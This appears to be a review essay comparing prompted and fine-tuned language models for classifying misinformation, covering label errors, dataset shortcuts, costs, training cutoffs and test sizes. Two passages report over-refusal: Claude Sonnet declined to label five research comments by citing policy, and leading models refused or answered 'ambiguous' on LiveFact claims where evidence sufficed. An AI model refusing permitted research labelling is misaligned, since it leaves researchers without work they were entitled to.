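When a model misclassifies 85% of 572 articles, the most likely explanation is that the labels "true" and "fake" got swapped somewhere between the dataset, the prompt and the scoring. Maggini and colleagues conclude that small language models lack the knowledge to detect fake news, but a model without that knowledge would score near 50%. To be wrong on 85% of the articles, a model has to tell the real ones from the fake ones quite well and then give the opposite label.

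Replies that the software could not read also counted as wrong, which may explain some of the low scores. But such replies would normally leave a model's F1 well above its accuracy, and Mistral's F1 on the Spanish articles was 0.144.

Qwen's accuracy on the Spanish articles was between 64% and 68% with one to nine random examples per class, but fell to 24% with ten. One more example per class is unlikely to cause such a large drop, but a change in how the labels were coded could.

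If the labels were indeed swapped, Mistral's real accuracy on the Spanish articles was about 85.5%, about one point below the best fine-tuned model's 86.3%. On the Portuguese articles, the best prompted accuracy without examples would be around 74%, far below the fine-tuned models' 98%. The researchers published their code, so someone could check whether the labels were swapped.

Even if these results are accurate, they cover only three small open models. Maggini and colleagues left out commercial models because of cost and reproducibility, and their hardware could not run larger open ones.

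### Comments that endorse a false claim

Lee and colleagues included commercial models in their test on Reddit comments. They used three claims that PolitiFact had rejected: that one billionaire couple owns almost all the water in California, that Donald Trump told Americans to drink or inject bleach to cure COVID-19, and that tattoos on Kilmar García's knuckles prove he belongs to the gang MS-13. For each claim, they labelled 100 comments that expressed belief in it, 100 that corrected it and 100 that did neither.

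The prompts contained no examples. RoBERTa was trained on 240 comments about each claim, or 720 in all, some of which were set aside to decide when to stop training.

| F1 score | Belief | Correction | Neither | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Gemini Flash Lite 2.5 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
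| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2, three billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

RoBERTa's lead is largest on comments that endorse a false claim, which matter most to anyone tracking the claim's spread. The small Llama model came close on these comments, but it scored very low on the "neither" comments, probably because it labeled far too many of them as belief. Among the other models with reasonably balanced scores, the best score on belief comments was 0.34.

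Much of that gap may come from the prompt. It listed three labels to choose from, "spreads misinformation", "corrects misinformation" and "provides neutral or unrelated commentary", but did not identify the claim in question. A model therefore had to infer the false claim from a single comment, while RoBERTa had trained on hundreds of comments about the same three claims.

The annotators also used "belief" in an unusual way, which for the bleach claim covered anger, ridicule and political humour. Someone who jokes about Trump and bleach isn't obviously spreading misinformation, and a model that labels the joke neutral is following its instructions. RoBERTa learned the annotators' usage from 80 belief comments per claim in each round of training.

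Lee and colleagues then tried labels written for each claim. For the water claim, "spreads misinformation" became "outrage" and "endorse". The change helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 more than any other commercial model:

| Macro-F1 | Sonnet, generic labels | Sonnet, labels for each claim | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water in California | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Bleach | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Tattoos | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

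With these labels, Sonnet's F1 for belief averaged 0.55 over the three claims, slightly above RoBERTa's 0.52. So the gap that Lee and colleagues treat as the main argument for fine-tuning disappeared when the label wording matched what the annotators were doing. RoBERTa kept its lead on the other two classes. The comparison is slightly biased toward Sonnet, because the researchers wrote the new labels after reading the annotated comments, including those in the test.

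Sonnet also refused to label five of the 900 comments, citing its usage policy. An older version of Sonnet labelled all five. The researchers attribute both the refusals and the low belief score to safety training, which they think made Sonnet reluctant to say that a comment "spreads misinformation" without strong evidence. They could be right, but the experiment doesn't distinguish reluctance from confusion about a vague label, and five refusals have almost no effect on a score over 900 comments. Refusals could matter more in a collection with more extreme content, where the refused posts may well be the ones a moderator most wants to see.

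Lee and colleagues balanced the classes artificially by having GPT-4o suggest candidates from 65,173 comments until they had 100 of each kind. They don't know how common each kind is in the threads. Because of this balancing, neither the prompted models' F1 scores nor RoBERTa's would carry over to a real thread.

### Fine-tuning large models

Encoders are not the only models that people fine-tune. Roumeliotis, Tselikas and Nasiopoulos (2025), in *Fake News Detection and Classification*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o before and after training it on 3,200 news articles. They call this few-shot learning, though 3,200 labelled articles is an ordinary training set. On 1,000 test articles, half of them fake, the results were:

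| Model | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.3% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.3% | 98.6% |
| BERT | not tested | 97.5% |

The 12.3% accuracy on balanced classes is suspicious for the same reason as the Spanish results. GPT-4o had to return a field named "fake", with 0 for fake articles and 1 for articles that are not fake, the reverse of what most people would expect. The dataset description is also inconsistent, with 0 for real in one sentence and 0 for fake a few lines later.

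If the coding was reversed, GPT-4o's accuracy before fine-tuning was 87.7% and the mini model's was 75.7%, which would put the larger model ahead, as expected. Roumeliotis and colleagues instead suggest that GPT-4o may have overfitted to its original training data. They tried two simpler prompts and still got low scores, as would be expected if those prompts kept the same coding.

Fine-tuning would then have raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 11 points instead of 86. This is still a large gain, because it cuts errors from 123 to 14 per 1,000 articles. BERT, a far smaller model, made 25 errors per 1,000.

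Teams that fine-tune large models on their own hardware usually use LoRA, which trains only a small addition to the weights. It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and learns two thin matrices, A and B, so that the model computes with W + BA (with BA scaled by a constant). If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With the setting that Maggini and colleagues used, A and B together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. This is why they could train models with billions of weights on a single graphics processor.

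*Fact4ac at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task* (Hoang and Nguyen, 2026) describes the winning entry in a competition to decide whether a paragraph of financial news was genuine or altered, without access to other sources. Hoang and Nguyen used LoRA to train six sizes of Qwen2.5, from half a billion to 32 billion parameters. The models were right 49% to 56% of the time before training, with or without two examples in the prompt, and 86% to 97% of the time afterwards. On the organisers' final test, the entry scored 96.3%, and GPT-4.1 with two examples scored 57.0%.

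Adding two examples to the prompt during fine-tuning mostly lowered accuracy. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 96% to 86%, and only the largest model improved, by one percentage point.

### Cues peculiar to a dataset

Hoang and Nguyen print one pair of paragraphs from the financial data. The genuine one reports that shares in the hotel company Hilton are up 11.2% since its last earnings report, and the altered one changes only that figure, to 0.6%. A 0.6% rise is perhaps slightly odd in a headline that also includes "Can It Continue?", but even a careful reader could not reliably tell which paragraph is genuine. A model that classifies 96% of such paragraphs correctly must be using something other than the meaning of the text.

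The model had probably seen the other version of the Hilton paragraph in training. Hoang and Nguyen split their paragraphs at random, so the genuine version could be in the training set and the altered one in the test set. The mistakes clustered on stories for which neither version was in the training data. Hoang and Nguyen say this does not indicate reliance on memorised data, but memorisation would produce the same pattern. To reduce these mistakes, they trained the final model on all the available paragraphs, which would help much only if the competition's test used some of the same stories.

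Memorising pairs may not fully explain the 96% score. With two versions of each story and 70% of the paragraphs used for training, a test paragraph's other version would be in the training set about 70% of the time. A model that got all of those right and guessed on the rest would score 85%. Reaching 96% would require either more than two versions of each story or alterations that leave some other trace. The model with half a billion parameters did as well as most of the larger ones, which also suggests that knowledge of finance contributed little to the score.

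The other datasets may contain similar shortcuts. The news articles that Roumeliotis and colleagues used come from a merger of four collections, one of them from the news agency Reuters. If most of the Reuters articles are labelled "real", a model can classify many of them correctly by recognising Reuters' house style. All the fine-tuned models scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on the Portuguese news, which suggests that something in the text reveals the label. The English headlines have about 17 tokens each, and so few words are unlikely to reveal whether a story is true in 95% of cases.

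Researchers can test for shortcuts by keeping all versions of a story on the same side of the train-test split, or by holding out a whole source. A model that relies on memorised stories or house style will do much worse on these splits. Neither Hoang and Nguyen nor Roumeliotis and colleagues report such a test, so their scores measure how well a model classifies more items from the same collection and give very little evidence of how well it would classify unfamiliar false claims.

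Memorising claims can be useful. People copy and forward the same false claims many times, so a classifier that has memorised twenty vaccine rumours would help a moderator who keeps seeing them. Memorisation becomes a problem when a new rumour appears.

### Reasons to prompt anyway

The first reason to prompt a model rather than fine-tune it is that there may be no training set. When a new rumour starts, someone can write a prompt the same afternoon, while two annotators need several days to label 720 comments.

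Prompted models are also easier to update when definitions change. Suppose Lee and colleagues decided that jokes about bleach should not count as belief. They could add a sentence to the prompt of a prompted model, but with RoBERTa they would have to relabel the jokes among the belief comments and train again. A fine-tuned model will also keep applying old health guidance until someone retrains it. Prompting saves less work than this suggests, because a changed prompt needs a new test, with test labels that follow the new definition.

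Unlike RoBERTa's weights, a prompt also contains a definition that people can read and object to. A moderator who disagrees with a decision can point to a line in that definition, although the model may not have followed that line.

The strongest argument is that prompted models have matched trained ones where labels were few, as GPT-5.1 did on the WhatsApp vaccine messages.

Another gap in the evidence for fine-tuning is that none of the four comparisons gave labelled examples to one of the strongest models available at the time. Maggini and colleagues gave examples to small models, and Lee and colleagues gave none to Sonnet. The baseline in the financial challenge was GPT-4.1, which was no longer a leading model by 2026, and the task probably can't be done from the text alone. Fine-tuned models might still beat a frontier model given a good definition and ten examples, but these studies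 don't test that.

### How many labels a trained model needs

Training the same model on 100, 200, 400 and 800 labelled posts could show how many labels it needs to outscore a prompted model. Maggini et al. and Lee et al. used fixed training sets, so the best available estimate comes from comparing different collections. Each row of the table uses a single measure, but the measures differ between rows.

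| Collection | Training labels | Best trained model | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news articles | 645 | 0.87 | 0.81 (Qwen2.5, 7 billion) |
| Spanish news | 676 | 0.86 | 0.68, or about 0.86 if labels were swapped |
| Reddit comments | 720 | 0.62 | 0.50, or 0.57 with labels for each claim |
| WhatsApp vaccine messages | about 760 | 0.79 | 0.79 (GPT-5.1) |
| Arabic tweets | 3,624 | 0.87 | 0.85 (Qwen2.5, 7 billion) |
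| LIAR statements | thousands | 66.7% | 66.5% (GPT-4) |
| English news headlines | 18,556 | 0.95 | 0.62 (Mistral Nemo) |

(For the Arabic tweets, the table leaves out XLM-RoBERTa's doubtful score.)

The number of labels explains little of this. Thousands of labels barely put a trained model ahead on LIAR, while 645 were enough to put one ahead on the partisan articles. How much the wording reveals about the right label seems to matter more. An encoder can learn to recognise partisan language from a few hundred examples. The wording of a politician's statement about the budget doesn't usually show whether it is true, so more labels can't help much.

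As a rough guide, a trained classifier should need fewer than 700 labels to beat a prompted small open model. Roughly matching a leading commercial model probably takes 700 to 800 labels, and clearly beating one might take one or two thousand, though that last figure is a guess. The type of classifier also matters. On the WhatsApp messages, a logistic regression on embeddings matched GPT-5.1, but encoders trained on the same labels did not.

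A team can find how many labelled posts a trained classifier needs to overtake a prompted model on its own data. It needs labelled posts to test the prompted model anyway, and it can train a classifier on the same ones using five-fold cross-validation, as dos Santos and colleagues did. Once it has 500 labelled posts, trying a logistic regression takes little extra work. If the regression's score is still rising between 200 and 400 training posts and is already close to the prompted model's, more labels are probably worth buying.

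### Running costs

Once trained, a small model takes very little computing time to run. Lee and colleagues measured 0.007 seconds per comment for RoBERTa, so one graphics processor could label a million comments in about two hours. The commercial models took 9 to 12 seconds per comment. With the five simultaneous calls that the researchers used, Sonnet would need about three weeks to label a million comments, although more simultaneous calls would make this much faster.

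The researchers put the price per 1,000 comments at $0.18 for Gemini Flash Lite 2.5, $1.32 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $3.11 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Those figures cover two labels per comment, one with the generic labels and one with the labels for each claim. A single label therefore costs about half as much:

| Model | 1,000 comments | 1 million comments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite 2.5 | $0.09 | $90 |
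| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.66 | $660 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $1.56 | $1,560 |

Lee and colleagues consider commercial models impractical as the main classifier for large-scale use. That's right for a platform that checks millions of posts a day, but $1,560 is affordable for a research team that labels one collection once, and it may be less than the cost of the human labels.

The prompts in this study had no examples and asked only for a label, and longer prompts would cost more. Eight examples of 100 tokens each would add 800 tokens to every call, or $2.40 per 1,000 posts at Sonnet's price of $3 per million input tokens. A 300-token analysis before the verdict would add $4.50, at $15 per million output tokens. The total would be about $8.50 per 1,000 posts, five times the price of the plain prompt.

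Suppose two annotators earn $20 an hour and each spend a minute on each of 720 training comments. Their 24 hours of work would cost $480, enough for about 300,000 plain labels from Sonnet, or about 57,000 with the examples and the analysis. Prompting is cheaper until the number of comments to label reaches that break-even point, after which training is cheaper. Medical professionals like those who labelled the WhatsApp messages cost far more than $20 an hour, which raises the break-even point. Reusing the test labels for training lowers it.

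Fine-tuning a large model adds a one-off fee. Roumeliotis and colleagues paid OpenAI $54.30 to fine-tune GPT-4o and $6.52 to fine-tune GPT-4o mini, which reached the same accuracy. Users still pay for every article the model labels, so BERT, which was one point less accurate, would be the better buy for most purposes.

Lee and colleagues recommend BART-MNLI as a free alternative for teams without labels. This 2020-era model scores how well each candidate label follows from the text, and takes 0.05 seconds per comment. With the generic labels its macro-F1 was 0.33, which is what random guessing gets with three equally common classes. Labels written for each claim raised it to 0.54 on the water comments, but the score was only 0.34 on the bleach comments and 0.27 on the tattoo comments, so the recommendation is hard to justify.

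A better way to keep running costs down is to have a large model label a few thousand posts and train a small model on those labels, though the small model will also learn the large model's mistakes.

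## New topics, recent events and claims the model cannot check

A classifier that scores well on a test collection may still fail on new rumours. Suppose someone posts, "The council shut the Eastfield water plant on Tuesday after finding lead in the supply." A model can judge this post by facts it learned in training, by its writing style, or by evidence that people add to the prompt or software finds on the web.

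Suppose a post states in sober language that a council has closed a plant. If the council acted after the developers collected the training text, the model has no information about the closure. The style of the post doesn't help either, because the sentence would read the same if the plant were still open. A report from a reliable source could settle the matter if the software found it. If the post said only "They've shut it again and we all know why", even a complete archive of local news might not be enough, because nobody could tell what "it" was.

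### GPT-4 and RoBERTa on newer statements

Pelrine and colleagues tested models on statements too recent for GPT-4 to have learned the verdicts in training. Most of GPT-4's training text ended in September 2021, so their collection, LIAR-New, contains 1,957 statements that PolitiFact checked from then until November 2022. They compared GPT-4, given a zero-shot prompt, with a RoBERTa model trained on about 10,000 older statements from the original LIAR collection.

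Three people also labelled each statement by whether anyone could judge it from the text alone. They rated 927 statements "Possible", meaning that any missing context did not prevent a judgment. They rated 581 "Hard", for claims like "Senator X is against the $15 million cut", where a reader has to work out which cut. The remaining 449 were "Impossible", because they made no claim or lacked context that nobody could supply, as in "The senator said the earth is flat". The ratings were difficult to make. In a first attempt with only two categories, two annotators disagreed on 72 of 200 statements.

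| LIAR-New statements | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-4 macro-F1 | RoBERTa accuracy | RoBERTa macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 91.0% | 0.737 | 79.4% | 0.573 |
| Hard | 74.0% | 0.688 | 63.9% | 0.609 |
| Impossible | 71.0% | 0.585 | 83.6% | 0.715 |
| All | 81.2% | 0.688 | 75.8% | 0.640 |

About 85% of the statements are false, so a rule that called every statement false would beat both models on accuracy, though its macro-F1 would be only 0.46. GPT-4 did best on the statements that people could judge, as expected of a model that draws on general knowledge. RoBERTa's macro-F1 was highest on the Impossible statements. It could use only the wording of those statements, so it had probably learned how PolitiFact's false statements tend to be worded.

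Training on one dataset doesn't transfer well to another. On CT-FAN-22, a set of articles that other fact-checkers had rated, the RoBERTa model trained on LIAR classified 50% of the English articles correctly in a three-way test, compared with 71% for GPT-4. GPT-4 also classified 64% of the German articles correctly, although the prompt was in English.

GPT-4 and RoBERTa made different mistakes on the 911 Possible statements that postdated September 2021. When GPT-4 gave scores from 0 to 100, it correctly classified 182 statements that RoBERTa got wrong, and RoBERTa correctly classified 82 that GPT-4 got wrong.

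Pelrine and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 would make fewer errors if it saw examples from RoBERTa's training data. For each statement in the older LIAR test, they found the training statement with the most similar embedding and put it in the prompt with its rating. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 64.9% to 66.6%, or about 20 more correct answers out of 1,267. A different wording, which warned that the similar statement might not be relevant, lowered accuracy to 63.5%. Adding the statement only when it was an unusually close match left accuracy at 64.7%. Unless the similar statement made the same claim, its rating mostly showed whether a different claim on the same subject was true.

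GPT-4 also changed during the study. With the same yes-or-no prompt, the March 2023 version classified 66.5% of the LIAR statements correctly and the June version 56.0%. Teams therefore have to retest their classifiers when a provider updates the model, even if the posts and the prompt stay the same.

### Allowing the model to give no verdict

With the prompt that let it answer 0.5 when it was uncertain, GPT-4 gave that answer for 906 LIAR-New statements, nearly half of the collection. These included 306 Impossible statements, 352 Hard ones and more than a quarter of the Possible ones. On the statements it did classify, its accuracy was 92% and its macro-F1 was 0.77, but about 140 of those statements were Impossible.

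With breaking news, "ambiguous" is often the right answer. *LiveFact* (2026), a benchmark for detecting fake news, changes the correct label of a claim as evidence comes in. Of the 4,222 claims in its December 2025 edition, about a third are real, a third fake and a third ambiguous if timing is ignored. Before the events unfolded, the correct label for 3,533 of them (84%) was "ambiguous". A classifier that could only answer true or false would have to guess on most of the claims. But leading models often chose "ambiguous" or refused to answer even when there was enough evidence to call a claim fake.

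Without such an option, models' answers seldom include a warning that their information may be out of date. In *CANDY* (2025), a test of fact-checking in Chinese, the answers mentioned the model's cutoff date less than 30% of the time on average. The models also made factual errors on 75% of a sample of 200 time-sensitive items, such as who the current president is.

Models can give outdated answers as fluently and confidently as correct ones, so their confidence is not a reliable warning. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on models' internal activity to recognise facts that had changed since the training cutoff. Given one changed and one unchanged fact, the classifier rated the changed one as more likely to have changed 80% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. This method could help teams that run open models, but commercial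 providers don't usually give users access to a model's internal activity.

A model's training cutoff date can be hard to find because some developers do not publish it. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimates the date by testing what a model knows about recent events. A team could use such an estimate to split its test posts into those from before and after the cutoff.

### Altered financial news

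Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, tested whether models could spot false statements without any source to check them against. They had GPT-4.1 alter 1,826 paragraphs of financial news from April to December 2025. It reversed the direction of a change, altered a number (in one illustration, a company's revenue growth of 8% becomes 28%), exaggerated the tone or substituted a different cause. Fourteen models then read single paragraphs and labelled each one as genuine or altered.

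Without examples, the models' accuracy ranged from 45.2% to 53.6%, where guessing would get 50%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 gave a usable verdict on every paragraph, so unusable answers don't explain their low accuracy, and they were in effect guessing. Adding examples raised the highest accuracy to 58.4%, for GPT-4.1 with two, although the paper's introduction gives the best result as 56.7%. GPT-5 Mini rose from 45.2% with no examples to 57.5% with eight, but smaller models got worse as examples were added.

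GPT-5 Mini's 12-point gain is less impressive because the model started below chance. An accuracy of 45% on a balanced set this large means it classified altered paragraphs as genuine slightly more often than it did genuine ones, perhaps because GPT-4.1's rewrites read more smoothly. Eight labelled examples could correct that tendency, but they could not show whether a company's revenue grew by 8% or 28%, because news about eight other companies does not contain that figure.

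Jiang and colleagues think that models accept plausible text too readily, and that readers can often notice such distortions from the wording. That may be true of an exaggerated tone, but 703 of the 1,826 alterations changed only numbers, which a reader would usually have to look up, as with the Hilton share price. So part of the models' poor performance comes from the task, and better reasoning wouldn't fix it. A newer model might do better because its training text included the original news.

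Models did much better when they saw the original and altered paragraphs together, with GPT-5.2 rising from 45.7% to 96.8%. But the task had also changed, because the models now knew which paragraph was the original and had to name the type of alteration. The original supplied the missing fact, so they only needed to notice, for example, that 8 had become 28. If they had seen both versions without knowing which was genuine, they would probably have had to guess again. The fine-tuned winner of the financial competition may have had a similar advantage from paragraphs it saw in training.

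### Misinformation written by language models

GPT-4.1's rewrites also show how easily a language model can produce false text in a sober style. The researchers' software had GPT-4.1 try again whenever a rewrite was not close to the original length. Some models accepted a Reuters-style report on McDonald's earnings that contained invented figures, but rejected a report that projected a fall of nearly 30% in Tesla's earnings. Such rewrites would easily fool classifiers that treat professional writing as a sign of truth, as the fine-tuned encoders in Belanger's study seemed to.

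Even software that recognised machine-written text perfectly would be little help in judging whether a single post is true, because many people use language models to translate or tidy up accurate posts, and a person can type a false claim by hand. Machine authorship may still be a useful clue in an investigation of an organised campaign.

### Test claims with published verdicts

A model has an advantage on claims whose verdicts were in its training data, which it won't have on a new rumour. PolitiFact's verdicts on the LIAR statements are on the open web, so any recent model may have learned some of them in training. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) gives the example of the claim that people made the COVID-19 virus in a laboratory. Facebook removed posts making this claim, then allowed them again in May 2021 as the idea gained serious attention. A model trained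 later can draw on that history, which was not available to a moderator in 2020.

A study tested one model, Qwen3-14B, on 2,554 fact-checked claims, first in their original form and then with names replaced by placeholders. The model received no evidence in either case.

| | Original claims | Names removed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.0% | 67.8% |
| True claims recognised | 42.1% | 13.1% |
| False claims recognised | 84.6% | 93.7% |

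Accuracy barely changed when names were replaced with placeholders, because most of the claims were false and the model now called nearly everything false. Lu and Setiawan take the drop in accuracy on true claims as a sign that the model had been recalling outcomes. It probably had in some cases, but removing names also removes what a reader would need to check a claim. "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19" became a statement that one placeholder had developed a vaccine to fight another, which no reasoning could verify. The researchers also ran an older model whose training ended before the events. Its results moved in the opposite direction, which is better evidence for recall.

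Lu and Setiawan worked out publication dates for the web pages supplied as evidence with the claims, and found that about 19% of the pages with a reliable date were newer than the claim. Accuracy was 78.2% when the model saw only pages from before the claim, and 84.4% when it also saw later ones. They attribute about half of this gap to hindsight and the rest to many claims having no dated earlier evidence. On a second collection, where few pages were newer than the claims, there was almost no gap.

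Labels that researchers make themselves are less likely to be in a model's training data until the researchers publish them. But the labelled posts may still repeat well-known rumours that fact-checkers have covered, and a model that recognises one of these will seem more accurate than it would on a new rumour.

### Breaking up claims and searching the web

In 2023, Xuan Zhang and Wei Gao proposed hierarchical step-by-step prompting (HiSS), which has a model split a claim into smaller ones and answer questions about each. When the model isn't confident of an answer, the software searches the web. The claim that the council shut the water plant on Tuesday after finding lead would be split into claims about the closure, the date and the lead. This helps with posts that mix true and false statements, because the model checks each part separately. It also gives the model more chances to make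 a mistake. If it judges each of three parts correctly 90% of the time, and the mistakes are unrelated, it gets all three right only 73% of the time. Splitting a claim doesn't supply new facts, so a claim about last Tuesday still requires a search.

Web search does not always help much. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on about 6,000 statements that PolitiFact had checked since 2007. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or answer that they lacked information. Models without search had macro-F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3, although some of the fact-checks were probably in their training data. Step-by-step reasoning helped little, and web search produced only moderate gains even though the fact-checks were online.

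The researchers then built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave each model the summaries closest to the statement it was judging. The best macro-F1 rose from 0.27 to 0.90, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. However, each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the database included the summary for the statement being judged. The models mostly had to find the right summary and copy the answer, so the score is weak evidence of how well they would judge claims that nobody has checked yet.

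Pelrine and colleagues gave GPT-4 PolitiFact's article on each LIAR-New statement, and it reached a macro-F1 of 0.986. With the final verdict removed from the articles, it reached 0.907, compared with 0.688 for the best prompt without an article. So a model can usually draw the right conclusion from good evidence, but that evidence exists only after a journalist has gathered it.

Search may be weaker still in languages other than English. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* audited six commercial chatbots on news from six BBC regional services, five of which do not publish in English. Nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English. A false story that circulates only in Hindi or Ukrainian may have no English page to contradict it.

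### How chatbots handle fresh false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has repeatedly asked chatbots about false stories in the news. The Decoder reported that between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of answers that repeated a false story rose from 18% to 35%, while the share of questions the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the change to web access and to developers making the chatbots answer more questions. The share of correct answers also rose, from about 51% to 65%.

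The results were better in July 2026, when NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR tested six chatbots with web access. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each. One question was neutral and the other assumed the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots corrected the story about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They also failed less often than ordinary web searches. NPR counted a search as a failure when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the story.

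The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested models on claims closer to breaking news. From February 2026, its reporters questioned ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about a claim just before publishing a fact-check on it. They found 39 major errors in five months but did not say how many questions they had asked, so the error rate is unknown. Many errors concerned pictures and videos. For example, several models said a fake photograph of a damaged Ryanair window was real.

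Full Fact asked the models again after publishing its articles. Every model that had been wrong about the window now answered correctly, but two Gemini models still described a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, which most people do not use. But teams that label posts generally use that channel and often choose older models because they are cheaper, so the objection matters less for them.

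In a later test, Full Fact asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. None repeated the main false claims on sensitive civic subjects, but some gave outdated information as current and presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it, according to Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. A classifier relying on an outdated rule could flag every post that states the new rule correctly as misinformation.

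Answering questions is a different task from labelling posts, so these chatbots' success rates are not equivalent to a classifier's recall. NPR's questions all concerned false stories, so a chatbot that denied everything would have got a perfect score, while a classifier that labelled everything false would wrongly flag every acceptable post. Each question also contained a single claim, but a classifier often has to find the claim in a post and decide whether the writer endorses it.

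The form of the request can also matter. When *CANDY* rephrased claims as questions, only 14% of the models' outputs contained invented facts, and most of the rest contained sensible reasoning or acknowledgments that the model lacked the relevant knowledge. A chatbot's answer also has room for doubts. Meta AI repeated a false report about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, then mentioned in its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation, which NPR did not count as a correction. A classifier that has to reply with 0 or 1 can't express such doubt, so its user would not know that the label was a guess.

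To learn how well its classifier handles new claims, a team has to test it on new posts that include both true and false claims. The team can date each post, test those from after the model's cutoff separately, and use only evidence that was available when each post appeared. It also has to keep replacing the test posts and any outdated examples in the prompt, which adds to the human labelling.

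## How much human labelling remains

A "zero-label" classifier still needs human work. Besides continually replacing the test posts, people write the definition or codebook, write or choose the examples, compare prompts and models, and recheck the classifier when the topic, language or model changes.

Three studies of health misinformation give an idea of the proportion of human labelling that remains. Dos Santos and colleagues studied the WhatsApp vaccine messages, and Pessianzadeh and colleagues studied the Reddit cancer posts. In *MythTriage*, Jung, Mittal and colleagues (2025) looked for eight myths about opioid addiction in YouTube videos, including the claim that kratom, a plant-based drug, is a safe alternative to opioids.

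| | Vaccine messages | Opioid videos | Cancer posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on the rules | 400 practice messages, four medical professionals | 20 practice videos, six clinical researchers | a codebook with seven questions |
| Examples in the prompt | 8 messages | 5 videos for each myth | up to 10 posts |
| Choosing a model or prompt | number of examples, on the same dataset | 10 models, with and without examples, on the test videos | 21 models, with zero to five examples per class, on the test posts |
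| Testing | 950 messages, four labels each | 305 videos for each myth, two to six labels each | 390 posts, two labels each |

The examples get most of the attention, but they take the least work in every column.

### The WhatsApp project

The four medical professionals had never labelled data for software before. Each began with 50 messages, and the team used their disagreements to refine the guidelines. They labelled another 50, then 300 to see whether they stayed consistent on a larger batch. They then labelled the 950 messages that became the dataset. Each person therefore labelled 1,350 messages, for a total of 5,400 labels, 1,600 of them for practice. At a minute per message, this would take about 90 hours of their time, although the prompt contains only eight examples.

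The practice rounds produced agreed guidelines, yet the prompt contained no definition at all. Adding the guidelines would have cost almost nothing.

The 286 misinformation messages in the dataset were enough to measure GPT-5.1's recall of 0.935 to within about three percentage points. Misinformation made up 30% of the 950 messages. If it had made up 2%, the dataset would have contained about 19 misinformation messages, and the margin of error would have been about 11 percentage points.

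### Examples for more topics, languages and labels

It may seem that writing examples by hand limits how far few-shot prompting can scale. The number of examples does multiply:

examples = topics × languages × classes × examples per class

A yes/no label with four examples per class needs eight examples for one topic in one language. Ten topics need 80 examples, and ten topics in five languages need 400. At five minutes each, 400 examples take about 33 hours of work, which is tedious but feasible.

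Fine-grained labels require more labelled examples. *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society* (2026) describes a prompt for sorting Luxembourgish news comments into five categories or none. The prompt included three positive and three negative examples per category, plus six more negative ones, for a total of 36. Adding these examples and detailed descriptions raised weighted F1 by up to about 0.3. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) tested a scheme with 49 labels, where two examples per label meant 98 examples in one prompt.

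The seven questions about the cancer posts have 35 possible answers in total. Four examples of each answer would make 140 examples, and repeating that for ten topics in five languages would take 7,000. The actual number would be lower because one post can illustrate answers to several questions.

Finding posts in rare categories is harder than writing them up as prompt examples. If satire makes up 2% of misinformation and misinformation makes up 2% of posts, someone would have to read about 10,000 random posts to find four satirical ones. Teams can instead search by keyword or invent examples, though invented posts tend to be more blatant than real ones.

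These figures are upper limits. A capable model may need no examples for a new topic, as the one-point gain for GPT-5.5 on the cancer posts suggests, and examples in one language may work for another. But confirming either requires testing the classifier on labelled posts from the new topic or language.

### How many posts a test needs

The number of misinformation posts needed to measure recall depends on the expected recall r and the acceptable margin of error d:

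n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) ÷ d²

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a recall of 95% and a margin of 3 points, n = 3.84 × 0.0475 ÷ 0.0009, or about 203. Only misinformation posts count towards this number, so if 2% of posts are misinformation, a random sample has to contain about 203 ÷ 0.02 = 10,150 posts.

| Expected recall | Margin | Misinformation posts | Random posts at 2% prevalence | Random posts at 30% prevalence |
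|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3 points | 203 | 10,150 | 677 |
| 95% | 5 points | 73 | 3,650 | 244 |
| 80% | 3 points | 683 | 34,150 | 2,277 |
| 80% | 5 points | 246 | 12,300 | 820 |

A classifier with lower recall needs a larger test, which is awkward because nobody knows the recall beforehand.

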